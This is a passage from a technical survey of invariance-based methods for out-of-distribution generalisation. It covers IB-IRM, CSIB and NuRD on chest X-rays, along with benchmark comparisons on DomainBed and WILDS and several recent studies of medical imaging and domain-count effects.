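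When every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, animal and ground predict the label equally well, and compression can therefore decide which one the encoder keeps. But it favours whichever varies less, and animals within a class may vary more than their backgrounds. The example also depends on a linear encoder. A nonlinear one could reduce the six values to their sign, which also takes one bit, and compression would then favour neither feature.

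Deng and Jia prove that linear IB-IRM fails when a straight boundary on the spurious features separates the labels across all training environments and those features have lower entropy in each environment. Such a boundary is easy to find when there are many features. If the spurious features take one value per label in each environment, a boundary probably exists when there are fewer than half as many environments as spurious features, so 49 environments might not be enough for 100 spurious features.

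Their remedy, CSIB, asks a person to check what the encoder has learned:

1. Train with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input into the part that the encoder uses and the part that it ignores.
3. Take a training example and make two copies, with the used part set to a very large value in one and a very negative value in the other. Leave the ignored part unchanged.
4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, the encoder uses the stable feature and training is finished. If they agree, the used part is spurious, so delete it from all the data and return to the first step.

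For linear classification, Deng and Jia prove that this works even with a single training environment. They also weaken the assumption that all test values of u occur in training, requiring only that any linear classifier of u that is optimal in training is also optimal at test.

Compression made the result much worse in a simulation with low-entropy spurious features and three environments, where the error rate was 18% for ERM and 50% for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM. CSIB had an error rate of 11%. On digits coloured as in the original Colored MNIST, CSIB reached 60.0% accuracy, IB-IRM 43.8%, IRM 20.4%, and ERM and IB-ERM 9.9%. IRM's score is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, which again suggests that results depend strongly on settings. CSIB also had human answers that the other methods did not. Such answers would be harder to get for photographs, since a picture with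 one learned feature pushed to an extreme may not look like anything a person can label.

Low entropy is not the only sense in which a spurious feature can be simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, count the bits needed to describe the predictor itself. They model a network as choosing the predictor with the smallest total of

bits to describe the predictor + N × extra bits per label

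where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits come from imperfect predictions. Suppose that a rule based on shape takes 500 more bits to describe than one based on colour, but saves 0.1 bit per label. Colour then wins below 5,000 examples and shape wins above.

Marty and colleagues tested this prediction on coloured digits with an added watermark, a pattern of pixels that reveals the environment but takes many bits to learn. The networks chose features in the predicted order. More data first moves a learner from colour to shape, and can later move it to a predictor that also uses the watermark. The entropy penalty in IB-IRM does not measure how many bits a rule takes to learn, because digit class and colour each take one bit in z, however complicated the rule that computes them.

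Maximal coding rate reduction, a related compression objective, has a similar problem. It trains an encoder to place each class in its own compact region and to keep the regions far apart. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* that an encoder using only a spurious feature can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score, even when a perfectly reliable feature is available. Requiring the same coding rule to be optimal in every training environment does not prevent this.

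They also trained a network on the Waterbirds photographs using this objective without the invariance requirement. In the training set, 95% of birds appear on the matching background. The network correctly classified 46.8% of test pictures with the opposite background, but only 10.9% of those showing waterbirds on land.

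## Chest X-rays: when the nuisance predicts the label

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines and in how common pneumonia is among their patients. A network trained on pooled images from several hospitals can therefore use the traces each machine leaves in its images to predict the diagnosis. These traces become misleading if the relationship between machine and illness changes in later data. Training the network to hide the hospital can also remove signs of pneumonia, because those signs are themselves evidence of which hospital an image came from.

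### The price of equal distributions

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, put a lower limit on the errors of any method that makes z look alike in two domains, A and B. If the label frequencies differ by at least as much as the distributions of z, then

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ · [d(y_A, y_B) − d(z_A, z_B)]²

Here ε_A and ε_B are the error rates of one classifier in the two domains. The Jensen–Shannon distance d is 0 when the distributions are equal and at most 1. If both domains supply the same number of images, the squared distance between the label frequencies is the mutual information I(y;e). The limit is therefore ½·I(y;e) when z is independent of the domain.

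The proof first notes that if z has the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses z must output each diagnosis equally often in both. The true frequencies differ, so the classifier must predict the wrong frequency, and therefore make errors, in at least one domain. The formula follows from the triangle inequality and from bounding the distance between predicted and true label frequencies by the square root of the error rate.

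Suppose pneumonia appears in 10% of the images at one hospital and 50% at another. Then I(y;e) is 0.147 bit, and the two error rates must add up to at least 7.3%. Counting gives a much stronger limit here. If the classifier predicts pneumonia for the same share r of images at both hospitals, its error rates are at least |r − 10%| and |r − 50%|, which add up to at least 40%. A classifier that makes no mistakes at the first hospital must therefore miss at least four out of five pneumonia cases at the second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it and calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

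These algorithms can also fail when the label frequencies are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs in domain A are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. In domain B they lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is right in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to the inputs from A and subtracts 1 from those from B makes the two distributions identical, but a high z now means label 1 in A and label 0 in B. Any classifier that uses this z has error rates in A and B that add up to 100%.

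They also trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer between collections of digits with different label frequencies. In all four experiments, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose for about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the labelled collection kept rising. This fits the bound, although other kinds of overfitting could produce the same curve.

### Breaking the link in the training data

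Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, propose nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), which changes the data before imposing any condition on z. NuRD needs only one training environment and the nuisance s for every training image, but not for new ones.

The method assumes that training and test data both have the form

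p(y) · p(s|y) · p(x|y,s)

and that only the middle factor, the link between label and nuisance, changes. An image of a pneumonia patient from a given machine must look the same in training and later. This would fail if, for example, one hospital began to admit only severe cases. The overall frequency of the label must also stay the same, although extra weights can correct for a known change.

The first step creates data in which label and nuisance are independent:

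p⊥(x,y,s) = p(y) · p(s) · p(x|y,s)

One way to do this is to give each training image the weight p(y)/p(y|s). Take 100 images, half of them with pneumonia, and let s be the hospital:

| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 45 images × 0.56 = 25 | 5 images × 5 = 25 |
| Hospital B | 5 images × 5 = 25 | 45 images × 0.56 = 25 |

After weighting, the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. If s is a patch of pixels instead of a hospital's name, almost no two images share a value, so a network has to estimate p(y|s). A network that memorises its training data would give every image's label a probability of 1, and the weights would change nothing. Puli and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four.

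The other way is to train a generative model of p(x|y,s), choose y and s independently, and let the model produce the image.

### Why the weights are not enough

On the randomised data, a feature that depends only on the nuisance cannot predict the label. A feature that mixes the two still can, and its relation to the label may change later. Puli and colleagues test this with a problem that has two input numbers. The label y is 0 or 1, and s is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean −a or a, depending on the label. The inputs are

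x₁ = y − s + noise with variance 9

x₂ = y + s + noise with variance 0.01

The value of a is 0.5 in training and −0.9 at test. ERM was right for 84% of held-out training examples and 39% of test examples. For this problem we can also calculate the best classifier with reweighting alone. It depends much more on x₂, which has little noise, than on x₁, and is right for only about 47% of test examples. The sum x₁ + x₂ cancels s, and classifying by it is right for 63% of examples in both training and test.

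The second step, distillation, therefore looks for the z that best predicts the label among those for which s adds nothing about y once z is known. On the randomised data, it maximises

E[log p(y|z)] − λ·I(y;s|z)

Training on this objective can get stuck at a z that contains only the nuisance and noise. Such a z has no penalty, and adding a little information about the label can increase the penalty by more than it improves prediction. Puli and colleagues instead train with the penalty I(y,z;s), which requires the label and representation together to be independent of the nuisance. A second network estimates this penalty by trying to distinguish real combinations of y, z and s from combinations in which s comes from another image. In the problem with two inputs, both ways of randomising reached 58% at test.

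### How this differs from making z independent of s

The variational fair autoencoder and the conditional bottleneck target I(z;s) = 0 on the original training data. In the table above, the hospital matches the diagnosis for 90% of the images before weighting, so a z that contains only the correct diagnosis carries 0.53 bits of information about the hospital and does not meet this target. On the randomised data, the same z carries no information about the hospital, so NuRD allows it.

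The penalty used in practice is a form of the separation criterion. By the chain rule,

I(y,z;s) = I(y;s) + I(z;s|y)

and the first term on the right is zero on the randomised data. If the second is also zero, separation holds. Since p(x|y,s) never changes, this remains true in the original data and in any test data of the assumed form.

The original condition, I(y;s|z) = 0, is weaker and even lets z contain the nuisance, which can be useful. Suppose that one machine's images show the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, and the other machine's images show "ill" or "healthy" at random. A z that contains both the apparent diagnosis and the machine satisfies the original condition. If each machine supplies half the images, predictions from this z are right 70% of the time, and a classifier can assign higher confidence to those for the first machine's images. Under the stricter condition, z can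 carry no more information about the diagnosis than the worse machine's images do, which is none in this example. This is the worst-scanner limit of Moyer and Golland. Puli and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the stricter condition can reduce accuracy.

### The guarantee and its conditions

When s adds no information about y beyond what z provides, p(y|z) on the randomised data depends only on p(y) and p(x|y,s), neither of which changes. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier based on such a z never has a higher log-loss than one that predicts from the label frequencies alone.

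They also prove that if some allowed z makes every other allowed representation redundant for predicting y once s is known, then this z is at least as good as any other allowed representation on every test distribution of the assumed form. It also has the most information about the label on the randomised data, so maximising that information finds this z or an equally good one. The result compares only allowed representations. A classifier that uses the nuisance can be more accurate when the link between nuisance and label stays as it was in training.

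All of this requires every combination of nuisance and label to have a positive probability. If hospital B supplied no pneumonia images, there would be none to upweight, and p(y)/p(y|s) would divide by zero. A generative model would have to extrapolate what pneumonia looks like on B's machine, and the training data would contain no images to check the result against.

Rare combinations also make the weighted estimates less precise. With the 90% link in the table, the weighted images give about the same statistical precision as an equally weighted set 36% of the size. With a 99% link, the figure falls to 4%.

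Learning to ignore a nuisance requires some knowledge beyond the images and labels. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any learning algorithm, there is a problem of this form where the algorithm does no better than guessing on some test distributions, even though one predictor is right 90% of the time on all of them. The proof uses two problems with the same training data that need opposite predictors.

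### Borders as nuisances

The X-ray experiment in the 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues combines two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test data reverse these proportions. The training set has 12,446 images and the test set has 400, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Half of the images in each set show pneumonia.

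The nuisance is the four-pixel border of each image. It lies outside the lungs, so it should contain no signs of pneumonia, but it contains traces of the X-ray machine. Nobody has to label the nuisance by hand, and the prediction network receives the whole image.

Puli and colleagues ran two other image experiments. The first uses Waterbirds, and the nuisance is the border of each 224 × 224 image, outside the central 196 × 196 pixels. The second uses a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 0 and 1, and the nuisance is the most intense pixel, which reveals the colour. In both, the nuisance predicts the label 90% of the time in training, and the relationship reverses at test. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

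| Data | ERM | NuRD, generative | NuRD, reweighting | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 10% | 68% | 75% | 75%, the most possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% | not reported | 83% | 90%, after training on balanced data |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 41% | 61% | none |

On the X-rays, reweighting raised accuracy from well below chance to 11 points above it. The generative version did little better than ERM there, and on Waterbirds its generated images were so poor that classifiers trained on them performed at chance on real images.

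Cropping off the border does not have the same effect. ERM trained on only the centre of the X-rays scored 39% at test, because the machine affects the whole image. NuRD uses the border to detect the machine's effects and correct for those that also appear in the centre.

Reweighting is only a partial correction. It scored 75% on held-out images with the training link between hospital and diagnosis, and 61% with the link reversed. These figures imply about 77% accuracy on the combinations of hospital and diagnosis that were common in training and 59% on the rare ones. For ERM, the same calculation gives roughly 95% and 30%. If the border had captured everything that distinguishes the hospitals, NuRD's two accuracies would be equal. Puli and colleagues say the absolute accuracy is too low for clinical use.

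Ordinary training is the only baseline. Puli and colleagues argue that other methods need several environments or a nuisance with few possible values. That is true of IRM, but coarser labels, such as the name of the collection, would have allowed more comparisons on the X-rays. However, Puli and colleagues chose all settings using only training data, an approach that failed for IRM on the coloured digits. The penalty weight λ still needs careful tuning, since raising it from 1 to 5 on Waterbirds left a few runs at about 50% accuracy.

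*Nuisances via Negativa* applies NuRD to the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, with the hospital as the nuisance s. NuRD's accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 65.3% for ERM. The paper also replaces the recorded nuisance with a damaged copy of the image. Shuffling the patches of an X-ray, for example, destroys the shape of the heart but keeps many traces of the machine, so a network trained on shuffled images can supply the weights for NuRD. The results were similar to those with the recorded nuisance.

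### Medical images in 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained networks still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that networks that compute features from microscope images of tissue are not robust to differences between medical centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measures how robust the features of 20 such networks are to these differences. The measure closely tracks how much classifiers built on the features rely on shortcuts.

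Removing information about the centre does not necessarily help. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tests ComBat, a standard correction that estimates how each centre shifts and rescales the features and then removes these effects. After correction, a score combining accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14. The average change was only −0.63 percentage points, so the correction was mostly ineffective but did little harm.

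A correction of this kind can do more damage if it ignores the label. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy tissue, and tumours make up 90% of the images from one centre and 10% from the other. Subtracting each centre's average turns a tumour at the first centre into 0.1 and healthy tissue at the second into −0.1. The gap between the two most common kinds of image shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

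An adversary gave equally unclear results on chest X-rays. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) trained an encoder on two collections, NIH and CheXpert, without using diagnoses. It then trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH and tested it on a third collection, RSNA. Without the adversary, a post-hoc linear classifier identified which collection an image came from with 98.9% accuracy. Adding the adversary lowered this to 85.0%, where chance is 50%. The area under the ROC curve on RSNA fell from 0.780 to 0.724, but its standard deviation over three runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096, so the drop may be noise. On CheXpert the area rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but the test set had only eight pneumonia images.

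Differences in label frequency probably do not explain these results. Pneumonia labels appear on 0.9% of the NIH training images and 2.4% of the CheXpert ones, so even if the features had the same distribution in both datasets, the two error rates would only have to add up to at least 1.5%. Bouaziz and Chebouba suggest that the adversary cannot remove every trace of the site without damaging useful features. Training the encoder on two collections helped far more reliably than the adversary, raising the area under the curve on RSNA from 0.674 to 0.780.

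In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions in three-dimensional scans. They trained a model only on features from a frozen network that barely change between scanners, and it did no better than one trained on the original scans with extensive artificial variation. They prove that if the scan contains further information about the label, then in every environment the best predictor using both the scan and the stable features beats the best one using the stable features alone. But the best predictor differs between environments, and it isn't available to a model trained elsewhere. Their method therefore supplies both inputs and randomly hides parts of them during training, so that the model can't rely on the scan alone.

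*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) provides the clearest support for NuRD's combination of two steps. One task is to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. Müller and Berens rebalanced the data by repeating images with rare combinations of label and nuisance, which has the same purpose as NuRD's weights. They also split z into a part for the label and a part for the nuisance, and penalised dependence between the two. Across their three data sets, the best models combined rebalancing with feature separation, and they beat rebalancing alone while using a similar amount of computation.

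The benchmark did not include NuRD itself. One of the benchmark's penalties, an MMD between the two parts of z, measures whether the parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent, so two identical copies would score zero. The VFAE avoids this problem because it compares z between groups with different values of s.

Generated images have improved since the 2021 experiment. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that adds a chosen abnormality to a real chest X-ray. The shortcut here is a second illness that often occurs with the target illness, rather than the hospital. Adding the edited images to the training data raised the area under the ROC curve by 3% to 19% on two test collections and removed most of the shortcuts. But each edit added only one abnormality, so the new images did not make the illnesses independent. The classifier trained with them tended to miss one illness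 when another was present.

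## Photographs from unseen domains: DomainBed and WILDS

In Colored MNIST and the chest X-ray test, researchers deliberately reversed a correlation. The public benchmarks DomainBed and WILDS mostly use differences that nobody designed, such as those between photographs and sketches, between cameras or between hospitals. Both test domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on several domains and then tested on a new one that was not used in training, even as unlabelled images. On such data, IRM and related methods have rarely beaten ordinary training by a clear margin.

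### How DomainBed compares methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. The first version covers nine methods and seven data sets. Two of the data sets are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and the other five contain photographs and other pictures:

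- PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.
- VLCS combines four photograph collections with five classes in common.
- Office-Home has artistic images, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs of 65 kinds of object.
- Terra Incognita contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, with each location as a domain.
- DomainNet has 345 classes in several styles.

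DomainBed holds out one domain, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the held-out one, then repeats this for every domain. It tunes every method by trying 20 random combinations of settings per held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the error margins include chance variation from the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

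They also gave ordinary training (ERM) better conditions than most earlier papers had. For the pictures, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 used in most earlier work on PACS and VLCS, and they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, since a network trained on the same object in many colours learns to rely less on colour. They left the digits unaltered because the change that would solve that task is known in advance.

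Under these conditions, ERM beat the best published results on PACS (85.7% against 84.5%), VLCS (77.4% against 75.9%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%), which mainly shows that earlier baselines were weak. It is fairer to compare methods that all had the same network and budget. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for six of the nine methods, with settings chosen without test data.

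| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM (sufficiency) | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Adversarial (independence) | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| Conditional adversarial (separation) | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
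| MMD | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average of the nine methods, only 0.2 points above ERM. The methods that target sufficiency, independence and separation all scored slightly below ERM. IRM loses a total of 6.6 points to ERM over the seven data sets, 5.5 of them on DomainNet.

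Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that some of the older methods might also improve with the same network and image changes, and they do not conclude that ERM is unbeatable.

### Choosing settings without test data

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule rests on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They compared three rules:

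- Training-domain validation holds out a fifth of the images from each training domain and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation also hides one training domain at a time, averages the accuracies on these hidden domains, and then retrains on all the training domains with the best settings.
- Test-domain validation uses images from the test domain. It is not a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how well a method could do with ideal tuning. To limit the advantage, DomainBed allows only one look per combination of settings, at the end of training.

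The next table compares ERM and IRM under each rule. The last two columns are averages over the five picture data sets.

| Rule | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, pictures | IRM, pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

On Colored MNIST, access to test data raised IRM's accuracy by 18 points and put it well ahead of ERM. On the pictures, that access helped ERM more than IRM. A poor choice of settings can therefore explain why IRM fails on Colored MNIST in this benchmark, but not why it fails to beat ERM on pictures.

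Hiding a second domain to choose settings gave lower averages for every method, even though it seems closer to the real test on an unseen domain. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so hiding two leaves IRM with a single training environment and nothing to compare it with. Settings chosen this way may not suit the final training run, which uses two environments.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain. It attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation images, the same problem as with the coloured digits.

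### WILDS: hospitals and camera traps

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue that recoloured digits and shifts from cartoons to photographs are useful for controlled experiments but seldom resemble the shifts that occur in practice. They cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image data set but consistently less robust on satellite images.

WILDS has ten data sets, which include text, molecules and program code as well as images. Two of them closely match the examples in earlier sections:

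| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image x | small patch of a lymph-node slide | camera-trap photograph |
| Label y | tumour or no tumour | one of 182 animal species |
| Environment e | one of 5 hospitals | one of 323 cameras |
| Number of images | 455,954 | 203,029 |
| Score | accuracy | average F1 score over species |

The F1 score combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. Averaging over species gives rare species as much weight as common ones, which matters because conservationists most need to track the rare ones.

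Koh and colleagues included only data sets in which the shift clearly lowers performance. They rejected several others, including one of street scenes from different places, because models still performed well after the shift. WILDS therefore tests how methods handle harmful shifts, but does not measure how common such shifts are.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that ordinary training did substantially worse on new domains than on familiar ones in all ten WILDS data sets, and that existing methods for distribution shift did not close the gap. Results for individual methods were similar on DomainBed's camera-trap pictures, where accuracy at new locations was 47.2% for ordinary training (ERM), 47.9% for IRM, 46.4% for CORAL and 49.3% (±1.4 points) for MMD.

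The two WILDS data sets pose different problems for an invariance penalty. In Camelyon17, tumours are equally common in the training and test sets, and earlier work suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. In iWildCam, each camera records a different mix of species, so independence and sufficiency conflict. The average camera also supplies only about 630 photographs, or three to four per species.

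### Comparisons from 2026

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* compares ERM and IRM with a new method, SaCRL, which tries to learn from the data which criterion to enforce. SaCRL measures how far z violates separation, sufficiency and independence. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three violations, the penalty is

−(1/β) · log(exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃))

When β is large, this is close to the smallest of the three, so the encoder is penalised mainly for the criterion it is already closest to satisfying. Training starts with a small β because early estimates of the violations are noisy and the method might otherwise settle on the wrong criterion.

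All the methods in the main comparison trained only a small network on top of a frozen ResNet-18, which keeps the comparison focused on the training objective. CIRCE, the third baseline in the table, enforces separation.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| CIRCE | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

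IRM again made almost no difference, while SaCRL gained 2 to 4 points over the best baseline. However, SaCRL's penalty weight was chosen using accuracy on the test domains, and ERM has no such weight to tune. The gain also disappeared in the one experiment with a fine-tuned network, where SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The hidden domain in that experiment was the photographs in PACS, an easier test than the sketches would have been. The paper suggests that the network was already close to its limit, because these photographs resemble those in ImageNet, on which it was pretrained.

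Freezing the network lowers accuracy far more than the choice of objective can raise it. On sketches, SaCRL scored 40.5% and ERM 37.6% with the frozen network, whereas ERM with DomainBed's fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 79.1% in 2020. Part of that difference comes from ResNet-50 being a larger network.

*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) proposes CRO, a method that looks for a classifier that would perform well in plausible new domains. After ordinary training, an adversary alters the representations to imitate domains consistent with the training data, and the classifier then trains against the worst of them. The method assumes that a hidden variable affects both image and label, and that its distribution changes between domains while the rule for the label stays fixed.

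With all settings chosen by training-domain validation, and so without test data, CRO reached 76.0% on Colored MNIST with reversed colours. This is about the most that a classifier can achieve without colour. ERM, IRM and the twelve other methods compared all scored about 10%. On the ordinary pictures of PACS, however, CRO did not improve on ERM, scoring 84.6% against 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM.

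*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) is a larger study of models that combine several kinds of signal. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks involving video, sound, text and machine vibrations. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods and describe most of the gains over ERM as marginal. For example, the best method scored 66.6% at judging whether speech was positive or negative, while ERM scored 65.6%.

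Some gains were larger. The best method for diagnosing motor faults scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. But the ranking of methods changed with the task. MBCD gained 5 points over ERM in recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but came last in fault diagnosis. The study did not include IRM or any task based on still photographs, so it supports DomainBed's general lesson but adds no evidence about the methods compared here.

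### More domains and fewer usable features

Adding training domains should expose more spurious features, but it also makes an invariance condition harder to satisfy. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse the objective

I(z;y) − λ · Σ I(z;e|y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of training domains. Each new domain adds terms that cannot be negative, so the best attainable value can only stay the same or fall. If the best representation satisfies separation exactly, the information about the label in z cannot rise either.

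The theorem alone doesn't show that extra domains are harmful. Suppose the cow and camel example gains a third country, where the camels stand on grass. A representation that satisfies separation can no longer include the ground, so I(z;y) may fall, but the method is meant to discard the ground. Discarding a feature does harm only when that feature would have helped in the new domain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on digits with varying colours and rotations. They kept the total number of training images fixed while increasing the number of domains. With a weak penalty, CORAL's accuracy rose to 72.0% and then fell to 69.4% as they added domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. The drop grew with each increase in the penalty, which supports their explanation.

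Their own method, MESSI, replaces the single invariant representation with six small networks called experts. Each expert aligns only the classes and domains it handles, and a router sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. MESSI's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.5% in the same test, so part of the decline may come from having fewer images per domain.

Theory about ordinary training also predicts such a decline. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, bounds how far a classifier trained on pooled data falls short of the best classifier for each training domain. With D domains and N images in each, the bound has the form

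√(A/(D·N)) + B/N

where A and B depend on the model and the desired confidence. The first term shrinks as the total number of images grows, but the second depends only on the number per domain. If the total is fixed at T, then N = T/D and the second term becomes B·D/T, which increases with every added domain.

Zheng derives a minimum number of images per domain, which falls towards a fixed floor as the number of domains, D, grows. With his illustrative constants and a target of 0.1, the minimum is 921/D + 50, or 142 images per domain when there are ten domains. That formula omits a positive term, and solving the bound exactly gives about 275 for the same ten domains. The floor is 50 either way. The constants do not come from a real image task, and Zheng has not tested the theory in experiments.

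The bound for new domains also includes a term for their distance from the training domains. Adding images to the existing domains does not remove this term. Earlier work reviewed in Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) suggests that more domains, or larger differences between them, help when each domain has enough data. Zheng adds that stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated predictors, tightens the guarantee when data are scarce. The guarantee limits the gap between training and test error, so both errors could still be high.

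### Rankings change with the strength of the shift

Most benchmarks test one degree of each shift, such as a particular art style or a particular hospital. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) instead added increasing amounts of random noise to MNIST digits. They trained models on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, then tested them on ten noise levels. The table shows the accuracy of a small network and a ResNet-50 at three of these levels. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

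| Network and method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, IRM | 78.7 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| Small network, IB-IRM | 86.1 | 68.9 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, IRM | 95.7 | 82.4 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-50, IB-IRM | 91.0 | 59.5 | 30.1 |

With the small network, IB-IRM was clearly the best of the three methods, and IRM also did better than ERM. With the ResNet-50, IB-IRM scored 6 points below ERM at the lowest of these noise levels and about 25 below at the other two, while IRM stayed close to ERM at all three. A paper that tested only one network at one noise level could have reached very different conclusions about these methods, depending on which it chose.

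The accuracies are averages over the best three of 20 models, chosen by test accuracy at noise 0.32, so they are probably too high for that noise level. The experiment also does not test a misleading nuisance, because the noise is unrelated to the label. It does show that a method's advantage can change quickly even when the kind of shift stays the same.

### Larger pretrained networks

The gains may be small because pretraining already supplies features that work in many domains. Nguyen and colleagues list an average accuracy of 59.8% for ERM with a ResNet-50 and 61.9% with DeiT-S, a pretrained transformer, across PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. With DeiT-S, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on Office-Home but fell by 5.2 points on Terra Incognita, where the background matters most.

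MESSI averaged 66.2% with the same transformer, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier method. An experiment on PACS separates some of the causes:

| Method with DeiT-S | PACS accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | 86.2% |
| ERM with six experts | 89.1% |
| Six experts, all domains aligned | 87.1% |
| MESSI | 90.9% |

More than half of MESSI's gain over ERM came from the experts, without any invariance penalty. Aligning all domains then lowered accuracy by 2 points, but selective alignment and the rest of the method together raised it by almost 2. The best version took about twelve times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50. The comparison did not include IRM.

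Lyou and colleagues' text-anchored bottleneck achieved larger gains on similar benchmarks, but it also depends on pretraining, because a language encoder supplies its class targets. These results show that a pretrained network can be improved, but not that an IRM penalty would improve it.

Pretraining helps less when the shift is unlike anything in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on frozen features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Both did equally well on clean digits. With the mildest noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. They suspect that such noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse under mild rotations and much better under strong ones.

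### Why the gains are small

The small number of domains may be part of the explanation. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home each leave only three domains for training, and the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires more environments than there are unstable features. But iWildCam has more than 200 training cameras, and the performance gap between those cameras and new ones remained. Having many domains may not be enough when each has few images of each species.

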